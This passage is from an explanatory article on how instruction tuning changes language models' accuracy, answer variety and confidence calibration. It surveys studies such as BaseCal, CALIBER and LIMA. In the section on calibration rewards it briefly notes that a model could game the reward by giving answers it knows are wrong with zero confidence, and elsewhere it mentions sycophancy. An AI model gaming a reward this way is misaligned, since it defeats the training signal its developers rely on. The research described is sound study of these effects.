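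The tuned scores also seem to be a poor measure of skill. With no examples, the tuned 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scores 17 points higher than the tuned trillion-parameter Kimi K2. With eight examples, Kimi K2's score rises from 67.6% to 95.8%, so it could evidently solve the problems. The required format is a likely cause of the low score. Tuned models had to return their reasoning and answer as JSON, a structured data format, while a separate small model extracted the base models' answers from free text.

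The choice of grading program also changed the results. On Math-500, a set of harder problems, base Qwen3 14B scored 10.8 points higher than its tuned version under one program and 0.8 points higher under another. For Kimi K2, which version scored higher depended on the program. One program failed to recognize a correct answer of one quarter because the model had used a different typesetting command for the fraction.

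The gains for some small models are too large for the grader to explain. On Math-500, tuning raised Llama 3 3B from 29.0% to 67.2% under the first program and from 33.6% to 64.2% under the second. SmolLM3 3B rose from 72.0% to 86.2% under the first and from 70.2% to 81.8% under the second. The tuned models improved this much even though their 20 attempts were probably almost identical. The far larger DeepSeek-V3.1 also gained 5.4 points under one program and 3.4 under the other.

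Munjal and colleagues also report that base models did better in six of the eight pairs on MedCalc, a set of clinical calculations, when neither version was given examples. The base version of Kimi K2 scored 76.2% and the tuned version 70.1%. These figures deserve less weight because there seems to be a mistake in the tables. The base versions of SmolLM3 3B and Llama 3 3B, which come from different developers, have the same score to two decimals in six of seven categories. The scores for base Qwen3 0.6B with one example also match those for base Qwen3 8B without examples in every category.

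Tuned Llama 3 70B scored 59.8% on the original mathematics problems but 22.2% on a version altered so that memorized solution methods would not work. Munjal and colleagues see this drop as a sign that tuned models are brittle. But they report scores on the altered problems only for tuned models, so tuning may not have contributed to the drop.

### Estimates about populations

Plečko and colleagues found a modest advantage for tuned models on a different kind of knowledge. They asked, for example, how common diabetes is among people of a given age, sex and income in the United States. For a yes-or-no question, they took the probabilities the model gave the two answer letters and rescaled them to add up to 1. If "A" for yes gets 0.01 and "B" for no gets 0.03, the model's estimate is 25%. This is fairer to base models than most tests because a model isn't penalized for putting the other 96%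 of its probability on text that isn't an answer.

The score compares the model's distance $D$ from survey data with that of a baseline that involves no knowledge:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \max\left(1 - \frac{D_{\text{model}}}{D_{\text{baseline}}},\, 0\right).$$

The baseline is a constant 0%, 50% or 100% for everyone, whichever is closest to the data. Suppose the true figure is 15% and the model gives 25%. A constant 0% is off by 15 points and the model is off by 10, so the model scores 33.

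Plečko and colleagues compared five pairs of base and tuned models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on 94 such tasks. In every pair, the tuned version did as well as the base version or better overall. On a number of tasks, tuning raised a score from zero, and less often it lowered a score, as in some cases with DeepSeek 7B and Gemma 3 27B. They do not consider the overall change substantial. The tuned models still did poorly, and the best averaged 17 out of 100, or 33 when the question asked for the probability directly.

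### Answers from supplied documents

Many products use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a collection of documents and paste the results into the prompt. Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy*, found that base models did 20% better on average than tuned models at this task. The result is surprising because tuned models are meant to follow instructions, including the instruction to answer from the documents. The researchers tested four pairs of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, all compressed to 4 bits per parameter, on questions with short answers. They counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer.

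The next table gives their percentages for Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, with ten documents in the prompt. In the first test, the model could write at most 15 tokens. In the second, it could write up to 200 tokens and also had to quote its evidence.

| Model | Base, answer only | Tuned, answer only | Base, with evidence | Tuned, with evidence | Tuned, with evidence and chat template |
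|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 31.5 | 21.1 | 35.8 | 32.1 | 12.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 28.7 | 28.3 | 40.2 | 38.0 | 0.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.9 | 34.8 | 40.2 | 35.8 | 27.0 |
| Falcon 7B | 22.3 | 21.0 | 26.7 | 21.3 | – |

The last column shows how much format can matter. Llama 3 8B fell from 38.0% to 0.7% when it received the prompt in its own chat template. Cuconasu and colleagues attribute the drop to wordiness, because tuned models given the template ignored the request for a short answer. An opening such as "Based on the provided documents, the answer is" uses up much of a 15-token limit. A person reading a chat would hardly mind the extra words, but the test marks the model wrong if it reaches the limit before giving the answer. Without the template, Llama 3 8B produced random text when the prompt held fewer than four documents. Both failures inflate the average advantage of the base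 models.

Format doesn't account for the whole gap, because the base models still led by 2 to 5 points in the table with 200 tokens and no template. In one example, the question was who played the Penguin in the *Batman* television series. The first document mentions Danny DeVito, for whom a screenwriter wrote the part in a film, and Burgess Meredith, who played it on television. Base Llama 2 correctly answered Meredith, while the tuned version wrongly answered DeVito.

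The scoring also rewarded base models for ignoring an instruction. Cuconasu and colleagues told the models to write "NO-RES" if the documents didn't contain the answer. Given one document that lacked it, tuned Llama 2 wrote "NO-RES" 30% of the time. The base model seldom did, and often gave the correct answer from memory, which raised its score. Removing the instruction made the tuned models slightly more accurate, but the base models still led. Someone who wants answers only from a company's own files may well prefer the tuned model despite its lower score, although it still failed to abstain in about 70% of these cases.

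Cuconasu and colleagues presented the work at a workshop in 2026 with the same 20% figure. Later studies have examined related questions without repeating the experiment. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found that few instructions in three tuning datasets depend on a text supplied by the user, which may teach models to give such text less weight. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) is consistent with this explanation. It found that when the prompt contradicted what a model had learned, most base models agreed with the prompt at least as often as their tuned versions did. Qwen3 8B was an exception, as its tuned version agreed with the prompt 18% more. Agreeing with the prompt is useful when the prompt is right, but it also leads a model to repeat the prompt's mistakes.

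Tuning can also be designed for this task. *RAG-Instruct* (2025) reports that 8-billion-parameter base models improved on all four kinds of retrieval task after training on instructions built around retrieved documents. The resulting models also outperformed existing open tuned models on various tasks. The deficit that Cuconasu and colleagues measured therefore seems to come from particular tuning recipes from 2023 and 2024 rather than from tuning in general.

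### Variety

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) examines the stages of tuning separately, which a comparison of published versions can't do. It uses two base models, one of them LLaMA 7B, on summarizing and following instructions. Models trained with RLHF performed better than models with only supervised training when the inputs differed from the training data, but their answers were much less varied, especially when the same prompt was run repeatedly. The loss of variety came from the preference stage, as one would expect from the reweighting formula, and was accompanied by a real gain in quality.

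*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared base and tuned models on tasks where predictability is a handicap. When asked for a random number, tuned models favored 7. In games like rock-paper-scissors, they became almost completely predictable in some situations, so an opponent could exploit them. Their creative writing tended to be more pleasant but less original. Models that scored higher on common benchmarks tended to do worse on these tasks.

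Models from different companies also give similar answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers fell into two groups, a larger one that described time as a river and a smaller one that described it as a weaver. The study did not compare base models with their tuned versions, so it can't show how much of the similarity comes from tuning and how much from overlapping pre-training text. Still, because of this similarity, asking a second chatbot may not provide an independent opinion.

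### Repeated words

A model's answers also depend on what has already appeared in the conversation, and tuning changes this dependence. Ren and Wang (2026), in *Automatic or Controlled?*, tested 15 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, seven of them base models and eight tuned. Each model classified nouns as living or nonliving, and every target word came up four times, with 1, 3, 7 or 15 other words in between. They measured the margin

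$$\log P(\text{correct}) - \log P(\text{incorrect})$$

and how much it grew between the first and the fourth time.

In base models, repetition raised the log-odds of the correct label by 5.0 to 6.9, and the number of words in between made no difference. With natural logarithms, that increase multiplies the odds by roughly 150 to 1,000. In most tuned models, the increase was smaller and tended to shrink as more words came in between. For Llama 3 8B, it was 6.9 in the base version and 2.1 in the tuned version, which multiplies the odds by about eight. In two tuned models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, repetition made the correct label less likely.

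In a second experiment, the models completed sentences in which many words would fit, such as one about why James had to see his doctor. Seeing the target word earlier raised its log-probability by 2.1 to 4.1 in base models and by 0.6 to 1.9 in tuned ones. On the classification task, people fell between the base and tuned models. Forty volunteers got faster with repetition, from 648 to 539 milliseconds, and the benefit faded with distance as it did in tuned models, but it never became a disadvantage.

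To find the cause, Ren and Wang switched off the ten attention heads (components that draw on earlier parts of the text) most closely tied to the effect. The growth fell from 6.9 to 2.6 in base Llama 3 8B but barely changed in the tuned version. The tuned model evidently relies less on these heads to link an earlier occurrence directly to the present answer. However, only the tuned models received a chat template, which may contribute to the difference. Ren and Wang also say they can't tell which training stage is responsible.

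### Asking the same model twice

Users can check a chatbot's answer by asking again, but getting the same answer twice is weaker evidence that it is correct when tuning has reduced the variety of answers. In the earlier example, tuning raised the probability of the model's most likely answer from 60% to 92%. If that answer is wrong, the chance of getting it in two separate attempts rises from 36% to 85%. Tuning makes the answers more consistent here without adding any knowledge about the question.

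Kalai and colleagues' two-answer remedy showed that disagreement between answers is still a useful warning. But asking repeatedly will not expose every error. For 31% of the places in Khalil and Mourad's trial run, tuned Gemma 3 27B did not produce the correct area in any of its 8 to 12 samples, so a user who kept asking would have seen only wrong figures.

Asking again in the same conversation is a weaker check than asking in a new one, because the first answer is now part of the text the model continues. Looking up a fact such as the area of a lake in an atlas takes about as long as asking again and doesn't depend on the model.

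## How tuning changes a model's confidence

People can't check everything a chatbot writes, so it helps to know which answers are most likely to be wrong. A model's confidence can guide them if the model is well *calibrated*, meaning that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The reweighting argument implies that preference training can worsen calibration even while it raises accuracy, and tests on open models generally show both effects.

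### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is *expected calibration error*, or ECE. Researchers sort $N$ answers into bins of similar confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin $B_m$ with the share of its answers that are right, and average the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 70 of them are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.2, and so is the expected calibration error (ECE). If the model also gives 100 answers at 50% confidence and 50 of them are right, that group has no gap, and the ECE for all 200 answers is 0.1.

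A low ECE doesn't guarantee that confidence is useful. A model that attaches 70% to every answer and gets 70% right has an ECE of zero, but a user learns nothing about which answers to doubt. Researchers therefore often report two other scores as well. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For the 100 answers at 90% confidence, it is

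$$0.7 \times 0.1^2 + 0.3 \times 0.9^2 = 0.25.$$

If a model is right 70% of the time and always gives a confidence of 70%, its Brier score is 0.21. The score would reach 0 only if every right answer had a confidence of 100% and every wrong one 0%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. At 0.5, confidence doesn't help to tell them apart. ECE also depends on how researchers choose the bins, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, so small differences in ECE between papers mean little.

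### Before and after tuning

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 documented how RLHF affected the model's calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite it as evidence that tuning harms calibration, and call it an exception among developers' reports.

Earlier studies had tested tuned models only in chat format, so the format could have caused the problem. Tuned models often open with words such as "Certainly", whose probability has little to do with whether the answer is right. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the effect of the format from that of the tuning. They tested six pairs of open models, each with a base and a tuned version, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, with four options per question. They measured confidence using the probabilities of the letters A to D. Both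 versions received each question in a plain prompt, and the tuned version then received it again in its chat template.

| Model | % correct, base | Tuned, plain | Tuned, chat | ECE, base | Tuned, plain | Tuned, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 68.8 | 69.1 | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0 | 78.6 | 79.3 | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7 | 69.8 | 73.0 | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
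| Qwen3 30B | 81.4 | 82.1 | 83.2 | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5 | 57.0 | 58.1 | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

With the same plain prompt, tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points and expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points. Adding the chat template raised accuracy by another 1.1 points and ECE by another 2.7, so tuning accounts for most of the increase in ECE. The template's share is a little uncertain because the chat prompt also worded the request differently.

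The loss of calibration varied widely between models, so the average is a poor guide to any one of them. With the plain prompt, ECE rose by 0.02 for Llama 3.1 70B and by 0.32 for Gemma 3 4B. In all three families, the smaller model lost more calibration than the larger one. The figures cover all four options for each question, including those the model would not choose, so they aren't directly comparable with results for free-form answers.

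Each tuned model had gone through its developer's whole post-training sequence. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, could look at separate stages because the developers of Olmo 2, an open model, had released a version from each. They asked the 7-billion-parameter version questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with free-form answers. These are the ECEs for several ways of measuring confidence:

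| Measure of confidence | After supervised training | After preference training | After training on checkable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.163 | 0.196 | 0.212 |
| Confidence stated in words | 0.300 | 0.227 | 0.205 |
| Spread of repeated answers over different meanings | 0.258 | 0.197 | 0.191 |

Measured by token probabilities, calibration got worse with each stage of tuning. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues mention two explanations from earlier work that could apply to the preference stage. Leng and colleagues found that reward models often give higher scores to answers that express high confidence, whether or not they are correct. Xiao and colleagues argued that preference training concentrates probability on one answer at the expense of others that may be right.

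The other two rows improve from stage to stage. These results come from only one small model on one set of questions, but they show that whether tuning makes a model overconfident can depend on the measure.

### Probabilities, stated confidence and agreement

An answer's token probabilities reflect how likely the model is to use that exact wording. A model that almost always names Paris may divide its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris", so each wording has only a modest probability. Tan and colleagues averaged the probabilities of an answer's tokens so that longer answers would not score lower just for their length.

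Stated confidence is a number or phrase that the model writes when someone asks how sure it is. The model produces "90%" by predicting tokens, as it does any other text, and nothing in the process links that number to the probability of the answer. Most chatbot users see only stated confidence, hedges and refusals.

To measure agreement, researchers ask the same question many times. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, define it for an answer $a$ to a question $x$ as

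$$s(x, a) = P(A' \equiv a \mid x),$$

the chance that a new answer $A'$ will be equivalent to $a$. For mathematics, they compared the final results. For other questions, they used a small language model to check whether each answer implied the other, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" would count as the same.

*Trained on tokens, calibrated on concepts*, a 2025 paper by Nakkiran and colleagues, studies calibration over meanings. This is measured by grouping answers that mean the same thing and checking whether the group's total probability, rather than the probability of a particular sentence, matches its accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues list the paper among those that found post-training harms the calibration of pre-trained models.

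In 2023, Tian and colleagues reported in *Just Ask for Calibration* that the stated confidence of tuned models was better calibrated than their token probabilities. Later results are mixed. Tan and colleagues tested three tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on five sets of questions, and stated confidence had the lower ECE in 13 of 15 cases. Zollo and colleagues found the opposite in nine *reasoning models*, which write out long chains of steps before answering. The average ECE over 36 combinations of model and task was 0.27 for stated confidence and 0.20 for token probabilities, even though the researchers had picked the best of ten prompts for eliciting stated confidence.

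Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked for percentages, and tuning clearly made the stated confidence worse in their test. The ECE averaged 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the tuned ones in chat format. Both values are so high because the researchers asked about each of the four options, three of which are always wrong. A model that responds "90%" each time is therefore off by 0.65 on average. A user would normally ask only about the answer the model gave, so the errors in everyday use should be smaller.

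Agreement did best in Zollo and colleagues' tests. With 100 additional answers per question, its ECE was 0.09 and its AUROC was 0.84, compared with AUROCs of 0.66 for token probabilities and 0.64 for stated confidence. It was better calibrated on mathematics, with an ECE of 0.04, than on factual questions, with an ECE of 0.14. Like asking twice, measuring agreement can't reveal an error that a model makes every time.

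Few people will ask a question 100 times, so Zollo and colleagues developed a method that needs fewer answers. They collect two answers to each of several hundred questions and record only whether the two agree. One pair is little evidence about a single question, but if 100 questions have similar token probabilities and the answers agree on 60 of them, 60% is a reasonable estimate of agreement for that group. A program can then assign a confidence of about 60% to a single new answer with a similar token probability. This lowered the ECE from 0.20 to 0.07 without anyone marking an answer right or wrong. The AUROC stayed at 0.65, so the method didn't make token probabilities any better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

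### Answers presented as the model's own

When someone in a chat asks "Are you sure?", they are asking about text in the assistant's turn. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether this placement affects the model's reply. They put each of the four options for an MMLU question in either the assistant's turn or the user's message, then asked the model how likely that option was to be correct. The model hadn't chosen any of these answers, including those the chat template presented as its own.

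When asked for their confidence as a percentage, the tuned models averaged 18 points higher for an answer in the assistant's turn than for the same answer in the user's message. The difference was 16 points when the researchers measured the probability of the reply "true", and 27 points when the model had to choose a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high". Expected calibration error (ECE) was also 10 to 26 points higher for answers in the assistant's turn, depending on the method. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an "ownership bias". Their explanation is that an answer in the assistant's turn is normally one the model found likely, so its position acts as a sign that it is right.

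The effect varied by model and task. With percentages, it was 35 points for Qwen3 30B and under 2 for Llama 3.1 70B. On school-level mathematics problems, it hardly changed the calibration of Qwen3 30B or Gemma 3 27B, but it did change Llama 3.1 70B's. OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.2 also showed the effect, with differences of 8 to 22 points on MMLU.

The user's message in this experiment presents the answer as part of the question and expresses no belief in it, so the test doesn't measure how a model responds to a user who insists on an opinion. The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict sycophancy, the tendency to defer to users, which should make a model more confident in an answer from the user. The percentage version also asked about "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other, so the answer's position may not explain the whole difference.

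Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose reducing overconfidence by moving the model's answer into the user's message before asking the model for its confidence. Software can do this without the user seeing it, and a user can get a similar effect by pasting the answer into a new chat. Moving the answer removes only part of the overconfidence. When only one of four options can be right, the model's confidences in them should add up to 100%. On average, they added up to between 198% and 315%, depending on the method, when the answer was in the assistant's turn, and to between 135% and 243% when it was in the user's message.

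### What tuning changes inside a model

A tuned model may be poorly calibrated because tuning erased information about which answers are right, or because the information is still there but no longer affects the output. To find out which, researchers examine the model's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the hidden states of base and tuned models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

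The researchers located facts in the model with a method called causal tracing. They ran the model on a true sentence, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and a false one, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and recorded every hidden state for both. They then ran the false sentence again, replacing a single hidden state, at one layer and one token, with the corresponding state from the true sentence. If this pushed the model's output from "FALSE" toward "TRUE", that position carried information about the fact. They repeated the swap for every layer and token to map where the information was.

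The maps for base and tuned models were almost identical. In both, the important positions were at the city, the country and the last token. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between the two maps was between 0.98 and 1.00 across seven sets of statements. The true similarity may be slightly lower, because Du and colleagues set the weaker half of the scale to zero before comparing the maps. On some sets, a single position still differed by as much as half the scale.

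They then moved hidden states from one model to the other. A state from the base model nearly always worked in the tuned model, but a state from the tuned model often failed in the base model. Tuning therefore seems to keep the old way of representing a fact and add new ones. This fits the idea that facts missing from a tuned model's answers may still be in its parameters, although the test sentences involve much easier facts than the area of a Russian lake.

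Du and colleagues also looked for directions in the hidden states. They found a direction for truth by subtracting the average state for false statements from the average state for true ones. This direction was very similar in base and tuned models, and the researchers could use the base model's direction to shift the tuned model's verdicts. They found a direction for refusal in the same way, by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. Tuning changed this direction. The base model's refusal direction had limited effect in the tuned model, although the tuned model's worked in the base model.

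Overconfidence has no such clear location. One candidate was a group of components called entropy neurons, which make the probabilities of all possible next tokens more even or less even without favoring a particular token. A change in these neurons could make a model overconfident about everything. Du and colleagues found largely the same entropy neurons in base and tuned models, so they can't explain the difference in confidence.

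Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied stated confidence in three families of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They had each model answer every question 50 times, then tried to predict its share of right answers from its hidden states before it began to answer. In the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, a single direction in the hidden states predicted this share with a correlation of 0.80. Another direction predicted the confidence the model would state. The two directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (1 means the same direction). The model's hidden states thus contained a fairly good estimate of its accuracy, but its stated confidence barely reflected that estimate.

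Miao and Ungar could also change the stated confidence directly. They asked each question with 11 different notes designed to bring out high or low confidence, and subtracted the average hidden state behind low figures from the average behind high ones. Adding a multiple of this difference to the hidden states while the model writes is called steering. They computed the differences in base models and applied them to the tuned versions:

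| Tuned model | Average stated confidence, steered down | Not steered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.6% | 88.4% | 98.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.4% | 87.8% | 95.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.6% | 63.2% | 90.2% |

They take this as a sign that tuned models may be overconfident because they fail to read out information that survives tuning. The steering experiment supports only part of that claim, because it shows that the base model's direction for *stated confidence* still works after tuning but does not show whether the separate direction for *accuracy* does.

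Miao and Ungar also combined the two directions into a correction method that estimates the model's accuracy on each question and steers its stated confidence toward that estimate. On a set of mathematics problems, this cut the ECE from 0.15 to 0.04 for Llama, from 0.35 to 0.03 for Mistral and from 0.36 to 0.11 for Qwen. These results appear to be for base models, and each confidence figure was the average of 50 steered replies.

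One of their findings may also matter for prompts. In Qwen2.5 7B, the directions for confidence and accuracy were weakly aligned (reaching 0.26) when the model only had to rate its chances, but opposed (reaching −0.63) when the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution. Asking for a confidence rating separately may therefore give a better estimate, though the evidence so far comes from small models.

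### Using the base model as a second opinion

If the base model is better calibrated, it can score the tuned model's answers. In the simpler version of BaseCal, Tan and colleagues give the base model the question and the tuned model's answer, then use the average probability it assigns to the answer's tokens as the confidence. On TriviaQA, this reduced the ECE from 0.17 to 0.03 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.34 to 0.11 for Qwen2.5 7B and from 0.21 to 0.03 for Olmo 2 7B. Over all five sets of questions, the ECE was 42.9% lower than with the best alternative that doesn't need answers marked as right or wrong.

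Running a second model takes time and memory, so Tan and colleagues also trained a small converter that approximates the base model's last hidden states from the tuned model's. The base model's final layer then computes the probabilities. This reduced the error by 35.3%, nearly as much as running the whole base model. It is better evidence than the steering experiment that information about likely errors remains after tuning, because the converter uses the tuned model's hidden states and receives no data on which answers are correct.

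Despite a good average, the full method still left large errors on Natural Questions, with ECEs of 0.23 to 0.32. Temperature scaling, which softens all of a model's probabilities by the same factor, reached 0.05 to 0.13 there, but it needs a set of marked answers. A factor fitted to one set of questions also often works badly on another, and BaseCal's converter did much better than temperature scaling when the questions changed.

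Zollo and colleagues found that the idea works poorly on reasoning models. They had the base versions of five Qwen3 models score the tuned versions' answers, with and without the reasoning that led to them. Their variant of ECE squares the gaps, which gives large ones more weight, so their figures are not directly comparable with Tan and colleagues'.

| Confidence from | Calibration error, lowest to highest of five models | AUROC |
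|---|---|---|
| Base model, final answer only | 0.41–0.66 | 0.46–0.51 |
| Base model, reasoning and answer | 0.22–0.33 | 0.34–0.43 |
| Agreement among 100 answers | 0.08–0.14 | 0.81–0.85 |

The AUROC values are the more serious problem. With the reasoning included, they are all below 0.5, so the base models tended to give wrong answers higher confidence than right ones. Calibration was poor except on WebQuestions, where the calibration error was 0.14 when scoring the full response and 0.20 when using agreement.

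Zollo and colleagues suggest that long reasoning is unfamiliar to a base model, and that the tuned model can solve problems the base model cannot judge. Their results on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, support this. The tuned models were right about 91% of the time, yet the calibration error for the final answer alone was 0.81. Confidence can exceed 91% accuracy by at most 9 points, so it must have been far too low. A base model is likely to assign a low probability to a number that directly follows a word problem, even if the number is correct.

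There is good evidence that BaseCal works for short factual answers from ordinary tuned models, but little evidence that it works for models that reason at length. Tan and colleagues list complex reasoning among the tasks they did not test.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers can also make calibration part of the training. When a program rewards only correct final answers, a model gains nothing from stating its confidence accurately. Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR, adds a reward for this. The model writes an answer and then a confidence $p$. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the additional reward is

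$$1 - (p - c)^2.$$

Suppose the answer has a chance $q$ of being right. The expected reward is then

$$1 - q(1-p)^2 - (1-q)p^2,$$

which is highest when $p = q$. With a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% earns 0.76 on average, while stating 100% earns only 0.60. The reward for correct answers has to stay, because a model could otherwise collect the full calibration reward by giving answers it is sure are wrong and stating a confidence of zero.

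In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) compared RLCR with their own method under the same conditions. CALIBER has the model state its confidence both before and after reasoning. The first figure should match the model's success rate over repeated attempts at the problem, and the second should match whether this particular answer is right. The researchers trained two models on mathematics, then tested them on new mathematics problems and on SimpleQA, a very different task made up of factual questions. The table gives the ECE of the confidence stated after the answer. "Before" refers to models that had learned only the required format.

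| Training | Math, 7B | Math, 30B | SimpleQA, 7B | SimpleQA, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.208 | 0.137 | 0.720 | 0.887 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 0.211 | 0.162 | 0.789 | 0.942 |
| RLCR | 0.092 | 0.029 | 0.546 | 0.437 |
| CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.022 | 0.296 | 0.399 |

On mathematics, CALIBER's better calibration came with only a small loss of accuracy. It scored 78.0% with the small model and 81.7% with the large one, about one or two points below the models trained only for correct answers. Those models' confidence was almost useless for spotting errors, with AUROCs of 0.50 and 0.53, compared with about 0.80 for CALIBER. All the methods may look slightly better on mathematics than they are, because Finlay and colleagues used the same test problems to choose which stage of each training run to report.

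On SimpleQA, which shows how far these patterns carry over to other subjects, all the models answered only about 5% of the questions correctly. After training for correct answers only, the larger model had an ECE of 0.94, so it must have stated almost complete confidence nearly every time. With CALIBER, its ECE fell to 0.40, which implies an average confidence of around 45%. That is much better but still roughly nine times its accuracy.

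The comparison also included a version of another method that asks for confidence only before the reasoning. For the larger model, this version had an ECE of 0.023 on mathematics, almost as good as CALIBER's, but an AUROC of 0.51. The model had apparently learned to state much the same confidence for every problem, in which case a low calibration error doesn't help a user tell which answers are more likely to be wrong.

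### Models and answers the tests leave out

Most of these studies, like the other paired comparisons, depend on open models, and the work on hidden states uses small ones. The GPT-5.2 experiment showed that the model was more confident in answers from the assistant's turn, but without a base version to compare, it couldn't show whether tuning had made the model less calibrated. Outsiders can still test how well a closed chatbot's stated confidence matches its accuracy, which is what a user most needs to know, but they can't tell whether tuning caused the result.

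The tests also tend to use multiple-choice questions, calculations and short factual answers, which are easy to mark right or wrong. A chatbot's reply may be a page long, with many correct statements and one invented date. A single confidence score for the whole page would not identify the date as the error. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider calibration for such open-ended text an unsolved problem, because researchers have not yet agreed on how to define its correctness or the model's confidence in it.

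## Experiments that change the tuning data or the reward

Comparing Gemma's base and tuned versions couldn't show which part of the tuning made the model lose the areas of lakes. Researchers can trace such an effect by starting two training runs from the same base model and changing one part of the tuning, such as the examples or the reward. Any difference between the resulting models must come from that change or from chance, and further runs can rule out chance. These experiments show what a change can do to a model, but not how much it contributed to a particular commercial chatbot's errors, because companies rarely disclose their training data.

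### How much tuning teaches

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued for a stronger version of OpenAI's claim that tuning mostly "unlocks" existing abilities. They tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 examples, using only the supervised loss. They took 750 of the examples from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote the answers for another 200 themselves, and took the remaining 50 from an existing collection of language tasks.

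Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other chatbots on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4 and 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. For the comparison with Alpaca, the closest to a controlled test, the researchers tuned the same base model on 52,000 examples. Raters tended to prefer LIMA's answers. In a separate test, the researchers tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 examples each time, changing only whether they filtered the answers for quality. Filtering raised the model's helpfulness score by half a point on a six-point scale.

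Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model gains its knowledge and abilities almost entirely in pre-training, and that tuning teaches it which format to use when interacting with people. They called this the *superficial alignment hypothesis*. Their evidence is mainly preferences, so it shows that tuning on 1,000 examples can produce answers people like, but it doesn't measure how many of those answers are correct.

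In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) examined the effect of tuning token by token. They had a tuned model answer a question, then gave the base model the question and the answer up to each position, and checked where it ranked the tuned model's next token. On average over 1,000 prompts, that token was the base model's first choice in 77.7% of positions and its second or third choice in another 14.5%. The remaining tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "However", "Thank" and the start of "Remember".

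This evidence is limited because the base model was given the tuned model's answer up to each word, and predicting the next word of an answer is easier than producing the whole answer alone. Counting tokens also ignores how much each one matters. In a 250-token reply, about 20 tokens would fall outside the base model's top three predictions, and one of those could be the number the user asked for.

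Lin and colleagues also tested whether a prompt could replace tuning. Their prompt, named URIAL, was about 1,000 tokens long and placed a general instruction and three sample conversations before each request to a base model. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and factuality. The prompted Mistral 7B averaged 4.63, compared with 4.44 for Mistral's own tuned version. It also correctly answered that Facebook had changed its corporate name, while the tuned version answered that it had not. For the weaker Llama 2 7B, the tuned version scored higher, 4.47 to 4.33. The researchers advise against replacing tuning with prompts in every case, and say that coding and mathematics may still need tuning.

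In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested more models and found that the advantage of prompting largely disappeared. They used MT-Bench, in which each task has a follow-up request and a language model scores the replies out of 10.

| Model | First reply, prompted base | First reply, tuned | Second reply, prompted base | Second reply, tuned |
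|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 8.28 | 8.78 | 7.14 | 8.25 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

The prompted base model gave a better first reply than the tuned model in only two of nine pairs, and Lin and colleagues had tested both of those base models. The gap in the second reply is partly due to the prompt, whose examples contained no follow-ups. When Zhao and colleagues added some, the base Llama 3.1 8B's second-reply score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the tuned version's 7.73.

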